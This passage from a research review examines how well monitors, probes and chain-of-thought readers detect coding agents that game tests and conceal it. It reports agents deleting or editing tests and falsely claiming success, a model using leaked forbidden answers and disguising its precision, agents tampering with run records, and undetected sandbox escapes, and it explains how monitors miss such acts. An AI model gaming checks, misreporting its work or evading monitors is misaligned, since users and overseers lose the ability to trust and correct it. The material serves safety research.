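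Kezendirane therefore wrote a prompt with two separate questions, whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the score. Only a "yes" to the second question counted as a flag. The test used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that was not instructed to cheat.

| Monitor | Manipulation attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two questions | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
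| Llama 3.1 8B, two questions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier prompt with a checklist | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |

In 29 of the 35 honest failures, the score overstated the agent's real progress, so Gemini mostly did not flag a misleading score alone and responded to the manipulation itself. Its AUROC on this comparison was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. The interval is wide because only 14 runs contained a manipulation attempt.

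The same monitor, Gemini, failed on a trick that its instructions didn't name. In scripted runs, the agent added unrelated orders to its list and completed them, which raised the completed share without advancing the task. Gemini usually described this correctly, but it flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 more. Its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, which covers this trick. A monitor for coding agents could likewise describe an unusual change to the test setup without flagging it, if the change looks like ordinary maintenance.

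### How often hacking and hiding occur together

A detector of hacks can also detect deception if agents always hide their hacks. Ozer and Nti measured how often agents hide them. They gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the agents not to edit the test file and did not invite them to cheat. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs, while the other five models cheated in 467 of 600. Two language-model judges then classified what each cheating agent had reasoned and what it had told the user.

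| Model | Cheating runs | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict and didn't disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

A perfect detector of hacks would flag all 467 cheating runs and nothing else. On Gemini's runs, it would look like a good deception detector, because 82% of its flags would involve an agent that saw the conflict and kept it from the user. On Kimi's runs, none of its flags would. This difference would come entirely from the agents' reporting habits.

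Many of the remaining reports are partial disclosures. In one task the agent had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol added a special case and told the user that its code included "the repository's expected 100°C compatibility value". A user could learn from this phrase that a special value exists, but not that it is wrong. A careful reader might investigate, but most users would probably take it for a routine detail.

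Researchers who infer deception from actions alone can mislabel runs in which the agent disclosed what it did. In Ghosh's first pilot, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, labels based on actions alone counted nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report, although at least one report described the edit as fixing a typo.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,532 paired tasks, defines deception to include misleading actions as well as misleading statements. One of its three groups of tasks covers agents that exploit tests or bypass specifications to appear successful. Under this definition, deleting the leap-day test could count as deception even if the agent admits it. Each run gets a single label, deceptive or not, so a detector could score well on these tasks by recognising hacks, false reports,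 or some mixture of the two, and the score wouldn't show which.

Training can also change cheating and deception in opposite directions. Anthropic took transcripts in which a model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had two versions of Claude Mythos Preview continue them, one with only its initial training on text and one fully trained. Cheating on tasks was much more common in the fully trained model, while deception and concealment were slightly less common. The comparison is rough because the cut-off transcripts may have made the first version more likely to misbehave, but it suggests that developers can't assume a model that cheats more will also conceal more of what it does.

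### The leaked answer

Anthropic describes an episode in which the cheating and the cover-up happened at different moments, so we can see which internal signals accompanied each. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a task whose answer was stored in a database, and its instructions said not to read those records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak, and widened its confidence interval so that the answer's precision wouldn't look suspicious.

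Researchers at Anthropic examined the episode with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations into nameable features.

| Moment | What the model did | Features that were active |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Wrote a query that was too broad | None of concern |
| The leak | Saw the answer and noted that it now had the data | Cheating, having privileged information, passing a point of no return |
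| The excuse | Reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| The disguise | Chose an interval that would look plausible | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

No worrying features were active during the search, which fits the view that the leak was an accident. An action monitor might still flag that step, because the query returned forbidden records regardless of what the model intended. The cheating features became active after the model had the answer but before it had reported anything, and the features for avoiding suspicion were active when it shaped its answer for a reader.

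In this episode, then, the activations contained something related to the act and something related to the deception, at different points in the transcript. A detector that takes the highest score over the whole run would merge them into one alarm. If it scored the tool calls and the final answer separately, a reviewer could see which part to check. Separate scoring would also suit the leap-day agent, whose deletion and report may be many steps apart.

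A second tool, which turns activations into short plain-English descriptions, supported this reading. At the leak, it produced "I cannot undo seeing this information". At the disguise, its output described an attempt to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability". Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can invent details, but treats a concept that recurs across many tokens as solid evidence.

This is still one episode from an early version of the model, selected by its developer and interpreted with the developer's own tools. Anthropic hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. It doesn't report how often the same features are active in innocent runs, so we can't estimate the false alarm rate from this episode. The model also wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a person or a chain-of-thought monitor reading the transcript could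 have caught the cover-up from that sentence.

### Why a deception probe may stay silent at the hack

A deception probe detects signs of a misleading statement, but when the leap-day agent deletes the test, it hasn't yet told the user anything. It may already plan to hide the deletion, or it may decide what to say only when it writes the report. In the second case, the probe has no deception to detect when the agent deletes the test.

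The model may also not regard the deletion as deceptive. The cheating agents that Ozer and Nti studied often described their choice as a reasonable way to settle a conflict between the test and the specification. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." Qwen3.7-Plus edited a test file after being told not to, and reported that it had "fixed a bug" there. Agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the 467 cheating runs, but called their approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating in only 34%. These shares are minimums for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose providers release only summaries of the reasoning.

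How a question is framed can also change a model's verdict. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a model that still recognises certain mechanisms as reward hacks but justifies them when it evaluates its own actions. A probe that responds to the model's view of its own conduct could therefore fail to flag a hack that the same model would condemn in someone else's code.

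Reinforcement learning may strengthen this effect. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that runs its tests. The reward didn't include any probe. On a 20-question quiz about whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation this way, the model approved in 6 answers before training and 10 after.

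In a second measurement, the researchers ran the same hacking transcripts through the model before and after training and applied a reward-hacking probe to its activations. The probe's score fell by 0.17. Because the text was identical both times, the drop must come from a change in how the model represents these hacks, not from the model learning to write subtler ones.

The shift also occurred without reinforcement learning. The researchers instructed the original model to write sneaky hacks, then fine-tuned a copy on those texts. Approval again rose from 6 answers to 10, and the probe's score on the fixed transcripts fell by 0.13. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model comes to treat hacking as more normal after producing or imitating many hacks.

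This evidence is suggestive at best. Four extra answers out of 20 could easily be chance, and the quiz measures the model's answers about hacking, which may differ from how it represents a hack while committing one. The probe's score could also have dropped for a reason unrelated to the model's opinion of hacking. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by FAR.AI, found that models that learn to hard-code tests can drift in ways that make a deception probe stop responding, even when the probe plays no part in the reward.

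If a model does come to represent hacking as legitimate, a deception probe that doesn't flag the hacking is working as designed, because it detects only whether the model represents its behaviour as deceptive. A developer who wants to know whether an agent deleted a test should therefore not rely on such a probe. Setting a probe's threshold on an early version of a model and keeping it throughout training would also be risky, because the probe's scores on identical text can change as the model trains.

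Deception probes are still more promising for the model's report than for the test manipulation itself. A model might represent deleting a faulty test as acceptable but still represent the claim "I fixed the leap-year bug" as false. The probe would then give a low score at the deletion and a high score at the report. Testing this requires labeling the report separately from the hack.

### Labels for misleading reports

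*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) provides labels of this kind for agents doing everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. The benchmark has 477 tasks in which something such as a broken file, a limit on searches or a notice from a supposed authority pushes the agent away from an honest result. None of the tasks involves software tests.

In one task, the agent has to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user that it couldn't read the attachment. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

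A language model audits each run by comparing the agent's report with what the agent had already seen and done. A tool result counts as known only from the following turn, so the auditor can't blame an agent for omitting something it hadn't yet learned. Failure doesn't count as deception if the agent admits it. The auditor sorts misleading reports into three types, which the leap-day agent's report could also illustrate:

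- **Falsification** is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. "All ten tests pass" would qualify, because only nine remain.
- **Concealment** leaves out a material fact that the agent knew, in a report that implies completeness. "All tests pass" would qualify if the report never mentioned the deletion.
- **Equivocation** uses evasive or downplaying words about a known problem. "I tidied up the test suite" might qualify.

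Across nine models, the auditor judged 424 runs deceptive and assigned a type to 414 of them. Of those 414, about 83% were falsification, 17% were concealment, and two runs were equivocation. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero for Claude Opus 5, which had 472 runs with a verdict.

In *DecepEval*, by contrast, Xu and colleagues judged Claude Opus 5 deceptive in 20% of ordinary coding tasks, and in 64% when the prompt added an inducement such as pressure or a reward. Their broader definition of deception, which can include exploiting a test, probably explains part of the difference. But Opus 5 also had high rates in their long office tasks, where the runs mostly concern what the agent claims about its progress. The tasks and judges also differ, so the definition can't account for the whole gap.

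### Probes that read the report

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the three labels. They didn't have access to the agents' activations, so they replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its layer 27 activations on the text the agents had written. They scored each run by its highest-scoring token. The training data combined real runs with pairs of deceptive and honest dialogues written by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

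The probes were tested on 332 real Gemini runs. The last three columns of the table show the share of deceptive runs caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1%, 2% or 5% of innocent turns.

| Target | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 19% | 57% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 | 0.943 | 18% | 36% | 74% |

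These are among the best results for probes on false reports by agents not instructed to lie, although recall is poor at the strictest threshold. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of innocent runs flagged could be higher than the rates in the column headings.

Concealment, as when an agent deletes a test and writes "All tests pass", is the kind of report most relevant to test manipulation. The result provides almost no evidence about concealment because the combined target adds only two deceptive runs to the 37 cases of falsification.

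Replaying the transcripts through GLM limits the conclusions further. The probe uses GLM's representations of text that Gemini wrote, so it can't detect a belief that Gemini held but didn't express. The claim and the tool result that contradicts it are both in the text, so a classifier trained on the words alone might do as well. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The auditor that supplied the labels was also a Gemini model, so the probe may partly be learning patterns specific to that auditor's labels.

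### Judges that accept a confident claim

The last column of the opening table covers agents that claim success without having manipulated anything. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied such claims in customer-service tasks, such as an agent telling a customer that it has processed a refund when the database contains none. Among 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models, 36% ended with a false claim of success.

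Language-model judges did badly at finding these runs. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and gave some of them the full specification of the correct outcome. None had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling false claims from real successes. On a second set of tasks, in which agents operate personal apps through code, the best judge reached only 0.54.

When judges compared a false claim of success with an admitted failure, they usually rated the admitted failure worse, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30 for identifying the false claim. Both runs had failed, but the confident wording of the false claim led judges to treat that run as a success. A monitor with this weakness would flag honest agents for review and miss those that falsely claimed success.

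Simple classifiers based on word counts did much better, with AUROCs of about 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on the app tasks. If reviewers could read 10% of the customer-service runs, they would find 72% of the false claims using such a classifier to pick the runs, and 13% using the best judge. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the same kind of task. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or vice versa, their AUROCs fell below 0.70.

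The 0.65 ceiling may not apply to current monitors of coding agents. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the app tasks, they saw the agent's calls but not the responses, so they often lacked the evidence to check a claim. The judges also had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, a broader question than whether its report matched the log. A false "All tests pass" is easier to catch for a coding monitor that can see a failing test directly above it.

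The finding helps explain Ghosh's perfect score from reports alone, because the agent's own account strongly influenced the verdict in both experiments. Ghosh's judge believed agents that admitted their hacks, and Advani's judges often believed agents that claimed success. A judge that relies on the agent's honesty will therefore fail when the agent conceals its manipulation.

### Overselling in real coding sessions

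Real sessions contain both kinds of misconduct. In the Transluce study, Zhang used one judge for overselling, where an agent's statements make its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and another for actions that weaken oversight without the user's permission. The second category includes agents that reason that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disable them.

The rates of about 2% for each behaviour come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Transluce's own sessions had far lower rates.

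| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Across both collections, only about 1% of sessions contained severe overselling, meaning that it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Zhang designed the judges to avoid false positives among severe cases, which makes missed cases more likely. Zhang also doesn't report how many sessions had both problems, so the two rates, though similar, could come from the same sessions or from almost entirely different ones.

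At 1.8%, severe overselling is about as rare as hacking was in the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts, so if a detector were as accurate as the one in that example, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. A separate detector for test manipulation would help, because a reviewer could start with the sessions that both detectors flag.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run a probe, a chain-of-thought monitor and an action monitor on the same unprompted test hacks, with separate labels for the hack and the report. Several studies did part of this. Ozer and Nti studied hundreds of unprompted hacks with separate labels, but didn't use probes. Jiang and colleagues used probes and labelled hacks, but their study had no reports to users. Zhang and colleagues used probes and labelled reports, but didn't include tests. Ghosh planned to study activations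 in the first pilot, but found no hidden failure in any of its 36 runs on impossible tasks, so there were no examples to train a probe on.

Two comparisons would help show whether a detector responds to the manipulation or to the misleading report. The first would compare hidden test deletions with admitted ones. The manipulation is the same in both groups, so a detector that responds only to manipulation should have an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that responds to deception should do better. The second would compare admitted deletions with honest repairs. The reports are accurate in both groups, so a detector that responds only to deception should have an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that responds to manipulation should do better.

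| Detector responds to | Hidden against admitted deletions | Admitted deletions against honest repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The hack only | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The misleading report only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

Researchers could start with the transcripts Ozer and Nti have released, which include 142 cheating runs with a clear explanation and 159 in which the agent recognised the conflict and didn't disclose it. Replaying them through an open model, as Zhang and colleagues did, would at least show whether a probe can tell the two groups apart from the text.

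Pooling all the runs would be a mistake, however, because Kimi K3 wrote 70 of the 142 clear explanations and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 98 of the 159 reports that disclosed nothing. A probe could score well just by telling Kimi's writing from Gemini's. The comparison has to stay within one model, which leaves much smaller groups, such as 30 clear explanations and 16 undisclosed hacks for Qwen3.7-Plus. A convincing test of whether the activations contain more information than the text would also need new runs by an open model that discloses some of its hacks and hides others. The probe could then read the activations of the agent that wrote the report.

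## Whether written reasoning still shows the manipulation

A chain-of-thought monitor can only use what the agent writes down. Before deleting the leap-day test, an agent might write that removing the test is quicker than fixing the function and that the user probably won't notice. Or it might write a sensible plan for fixing the function and then delete the test anyway, or write nothing. The action log contains the deletion in all three cases, but the agent leaves direct evidence of its intent only in the first.

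### The early success

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning on coding tasks. The stronger model often wrote out its plan to get past the tests, so GPT-4o could catch hacks that a monitor of actions alone often missed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such monitors reliably catch coding hacks, while results on other kinds of misbehaviour are mixed. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for suspicious thoughts can teach it to hide them and keep hacking.

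The advantage of reading the agent's reasoning over monitoring actions alone seems smaller in later tests. In RH-Detect, removing the reasoning lowered the best monitor's AUROC by less than 0.03. RH-Detect and the earlier experiment used different hacks and measures, and the 2026 monitors are better at reading code than GPT-4o was. A monitor that can identify what a change to a test file does from the code gains less from the agent's explanation.

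OpenAI researchers then studied monitorability more broadly, defining it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Monitorability*). They found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, at the scale they examined, did little to reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents this work, says reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

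Guan and colleagues were also able to improve monitoring by asking the model a follow-up question and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answer. A developer could ask the leap-day agent whether it changed any tests, then read the reasoning behind its reply. The reply itself is less reliable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models sometimes failed to admit an attempt to cheat when questioned about it, and described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some said the cheating was allowed, which UK AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

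### Innocent reasoning and rewarded hacks

Reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody penalises suspicious thoughts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that rewarding the wrong behaviour is enough to cause this. A coding environment does so when it counts a run with a deleted test as a pass. Yan and Hewitt built three tasks, each with one reward that matched the instructions and another that contradicted them.

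| Task | Stated goal | What the flawed reward favoured | Hack rate after training | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly, where people had rated them equal | Preferring the response from Gemini | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

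The ranges cover three open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of each on the correct reward, as a control, and another on the flawed reward. Both copies received the same prompts. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, was given the stated goal, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer. Its task was to classify whether the model was pursuing the stated goal or a different one, and it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

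The score in the table comes from Guan and colleagues:

score = min(1, recall / R) × √(c₁ × c₀)

Recall is the share of hacks by the flawed-reward copy that the monitor flags. The share of that copy's other answers that the monitor clears is c₁, and c₀ is the share of the control copy's answers that it clears. R is the estimated share of hacks that the flawed reward caused:

R = (h₁ − h₀) / h₁

Here h₁ is the hack rate of the flawed-reward copy and h₀ that of the control. The coding task needs this correction because any program that passes some tests and fails others counts as a hack, even an honest attempt with a bug. For gpt-oss-20b, h₀ was 15% and h₁ was 67%, so R is about 0.78. If a monitor flagged 18% of the hacks and cleared 95% of everything else, it would score (0.18 / 0.78) × 0.95, or about 0.22.

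Yan and Hewitt also use a simpler score for whether the reasoning reveals which reward the model was trained on. They multiply the share of the flawed-reward copy's answers that the monitor flags by the share of the control copy's answers that it clears. The best result on either score is 0.34, which comes from this simpler score for gpt-oss-120b on the length task. A monitor that flagged answers by coin toss would score 0.25.

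These scores penalise missed hacks heavily, so they understate the practical value of a monitor that flags few transcripts but is usually right. A monitor that caught 18% of the hacks on the length task and raised no false alarms would score only 0.18, below the coin toss, even though all its flags would be correct. The low recall is still a serious problem for a developer who relies on the reasoning alone.

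A stronger monitor helped only a little. GPT-5.6 Luna beat the older GPT-4.1 mini by an average of 0.09 on the main score and 0.12 on the simpler one. On the judging task, it found no more hacks than GPT-4.1 mini did, because the monitored models rarely mentioned favouring Gemini.

The reasoning failed differently in the other two tasks. On the length task, the models mainly reasoned about staying within the limit but sometimes wrote three times as many words as allowed. On the coding task, the two gpt-oss models sometimes drafted the program in their reasoning, which let the monitor check it for bugs. In other training runs, their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had almost nothing to read.

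Reasoning can lead a model to hack even when the hack doesn't appear in it. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from the models that had learned to exceed the word limit and gave it to the original models, which then exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of their answers. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, and long answers followed. Similarly, a plan to "simplify the test suite" could lead a coding agent to delete a test, even if the plan contained nothing that a monitor would recognise as intent to cheat.

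### What the log can and can't replace

None of these tasks involves editing tests. The models gave a single answer without using tools, and the coding task rewarded only programs that failed a test, whereas a real loophole usually rewards correct programs too. The monitor was also at a disadvantage because it never saw the answers. Counting words would expose every hack in the length task, and running all ten tests would do the same in the coding task.

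For the leap-day agent, the equivalent check is comparing the files, which reveals the deletion even if the reasoning sounds innocent. People can therefore still detect concealed test manipulation when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

The log is much weaker evidence of intent. An agent that believed a note calling the test obsolete and an agent that only wanted a passing score can leave identical logs if neither explains its actions. The developer needs to know which case it is, because the fix is to correct the note in the first case and to change the training in the second. Activations might help tell them apart, but researchers have tested reward-hacking probes mostly on hacks that were also visible in the text.

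### When the task needs reasoning but the hack doesn't

One reply to results like these is that reasoning should stay informative on hard tasks. If a model can't reach an answer without writing out the steps, those steps can't be a justification it made up afterwards. Bürger and colleagues attribute this argument to Emmons and colleagues, who found almost perfect monitorability in experiments where the model needed its reasoning.

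Bürger and colleagues tested the argument on difficult classification problems with four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. In one task, the model has to diagnose a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as sex. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. To find out whether an attribute had influenced the diagnosis, they compared the model's accuracy with and without it:

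R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the attribute in the prompt and p₀ the chance without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. The calculation has the same form as Yan and Hewitt's R. It gives a minimum share of the correct answers that the attribute influenced, but can't show which ones.

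The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning, even though they needed the reasoning to reach the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, but take another factor into account without mentioning it.

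Coding agents could do the same. The leap-day agent may need pages of reasoning to understand the date function but none to decide to delete the test, and writing "All tests pass" takes no planning either. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour requires many consecutive steps of thought. If they are right, an elaborate hack, such as a special case disguised as ordinary date arithmetic, is more likely than a simple deletion to appear in the reasoning. A reasoning monitor could then catch some disguised code that is hard to find in the log, and a log monitor could easily find deletions that the reasoning doesn't mention.

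The danger is greatest when only the agent's reasoning points to a problem. The Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases. A deleted test leaves evidence outside the reasoning, but often only the reasoning can show why the agent deleted it.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, even when there is plenty of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked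 directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

A coding agent might likewise write that the leap-day test is obsolete when nothing in the repository supports that. A monitor that accepts this explanation will treat deleting the test as maintenance. The monitor has to check the agent's reason against the files, as well as the final report against the test results.

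### Frontier models in 2026

Evidence from the largest models became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that none of 13 models scored above 15.4% on a test of their ability to control their written reasoning, and it considered reasoning generally easy to monitor. Later that year, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

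AISI found a similar trend across developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The results come from pre-release tests of frontier models. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the measurements.

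AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take the same student about 6 minutes.

Deciding to delete a failing test is much easier than solving a six-minute mathematics problem, so earlier models could probably have made that decision silently too. The change matters more for complicated hacks. If the ability carries over from mathematics to code, a model could work out a disguised special case without writing down any steps, and reading its reasoning would lose its advantage on the hacks that are hardest to find in the log.

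AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This test shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often they leave content out unprompted.

Another experiment tested a monitor that read only the agent's actions. The models had to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

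The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't describe the product customers use.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that action monitors can make up for silent reasoning, since a capable model can choose actions that look harmless. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Test deletion is also easier to detect than a sandbox escape, because a developer knows in advance which files hold the tests and can check them automatically, even if the command that changed them looked ordinary. The sandbox result is more worrying for special cases in the code, because a developer doesn't know in advance where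 to look for them.

### Agents that know about the monitor

Monitoring can change what agents write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were monitored. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Agents may therefore reason differently in tests than in ordinary work, so a monitor's recall on test transcripts may not hold for a company's daily traffic.

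An agent's written reasoning can also help a monitor detect manipulation when the log has been damaged. A monitor that reads only the log depends on that record being complete. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. A developer who protects the log, for example by signing each tool call outside the agent's reach, depends less on the reasoning.

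AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect the decline to continue. Models that predict text better at the end of pretraining can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

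### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Some of the damage appears to be reversible. Yan and Hewitt noticed that models mostly discuss what is in the prompt, so they added a description of what the training rewards to the prompt. To get this description, they gave another language model a sample of answers with their rewards after a first training run and had it propose eight explanations. They kept the one that most increased the original model's reward when placed in the prompt.

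They then trained the original model again, with the description of the reward in half of the prompts used to generate answers. They removed the description when training the model on those answers, so that it would learn to mention the reward without being given a description. In one description for the coding task, they correctly stated that the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. The models began to write remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

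On average across the three tasks, the method raised the monitor's recall from 18% to 85% but lowered the hack rate only from 87% to 79%. It also caused more false alarms on models trained with the correct reward, mainly on the judging task. The description for that task told the model to score the responses equally "regardless of response quality", which sounded suspicious although it led to the right answers.

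This method could help a developer who doesn't yet know about a loophole that lets an agent manipulate tests. If runs with fewer remaining tests keep earning high rewards, the description might include that pattern, and the retrained agent might mention it before deleting any tests. Yan and Hewitt haven't tried this with agents that can edit tests.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present a method that needs no description of the reward. It adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. The method uses no labelled hacks, and because it uses no monitor, it avoids teaching the model to evade one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

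However, reasoning can predict an action without explaining it. "I will now remove the leap-day test" predicts the deletion, but the log already records that. To show whether the agent meant to mislead the user, the reasoning would also have to include why the agent removed the test and what it intended to say about the removal.

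## Whether detectors tested on prompted cheating catch unprompted cheating

If a user tells the leap-day agent to make the tests pass by any means, it may well delete the test. Researchers often use instructions like this because unprompted cheating can be too rare to train a detector on. When Jiang and colleagues told their agent only that the tests were read-only, it never cheated in 160 runs, so they rewrote the prompt to say that hard-coded answers were acceptable. Real users rarely give such permission, so a detector that scores well on prompted cheating is useful only if it also catches unprompted cheating.

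The difference between prompted and unprompted cheating matters most for probes and other detectors that learn from labelled hacks. METR's monitors had no such training, and METR tested them on unprompted hacks.

### What an invitation can teach a probe

A probe trained on prompted cheating, like one trained on instructed lies, may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the behaviour. If every cheating run in its training data came from an agent told to cheat, and every honest run from one told not to, the probe could miss an agent that deletes the leap-day test without being told to. It could also flag an agent that was allowed to cheat but fixed the code instead.

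Jayabahu tested for this problem in lie detection. The probes learned to distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones. Jayabahu then checked whether, among trials with a deceptive instruction, the probes could distinguish lies from truthful answers. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In the second case, the probe usually gave truthful answers higher deception scores than lies.

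HackTrace avoids this problem because its hacked and honest runs share the same prompts, so the permission alone can't separate the two groups.

Even when honest and cheating transcripts share a prompt, other clues can distinguish them. If the prompt permits cheating, a hack follows the instructions and is also more predictable to the model. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the effect of predictability by showing a model example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made a wrong answer more predictable than a right one. In this setting, the main probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.399 for telling true answers from false ones, where chance is 0.5.

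The same study also tested a probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset that pairs honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.90 when both kinds of answer appeared under a role-play prompt, but fell to 0.639 when the true answer was the less predictable one and to 0.032 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction. Pairing replies to the same prompt had removed the role-play prompt as a misleading clue, but not predictability or compliance with formatting instructions.

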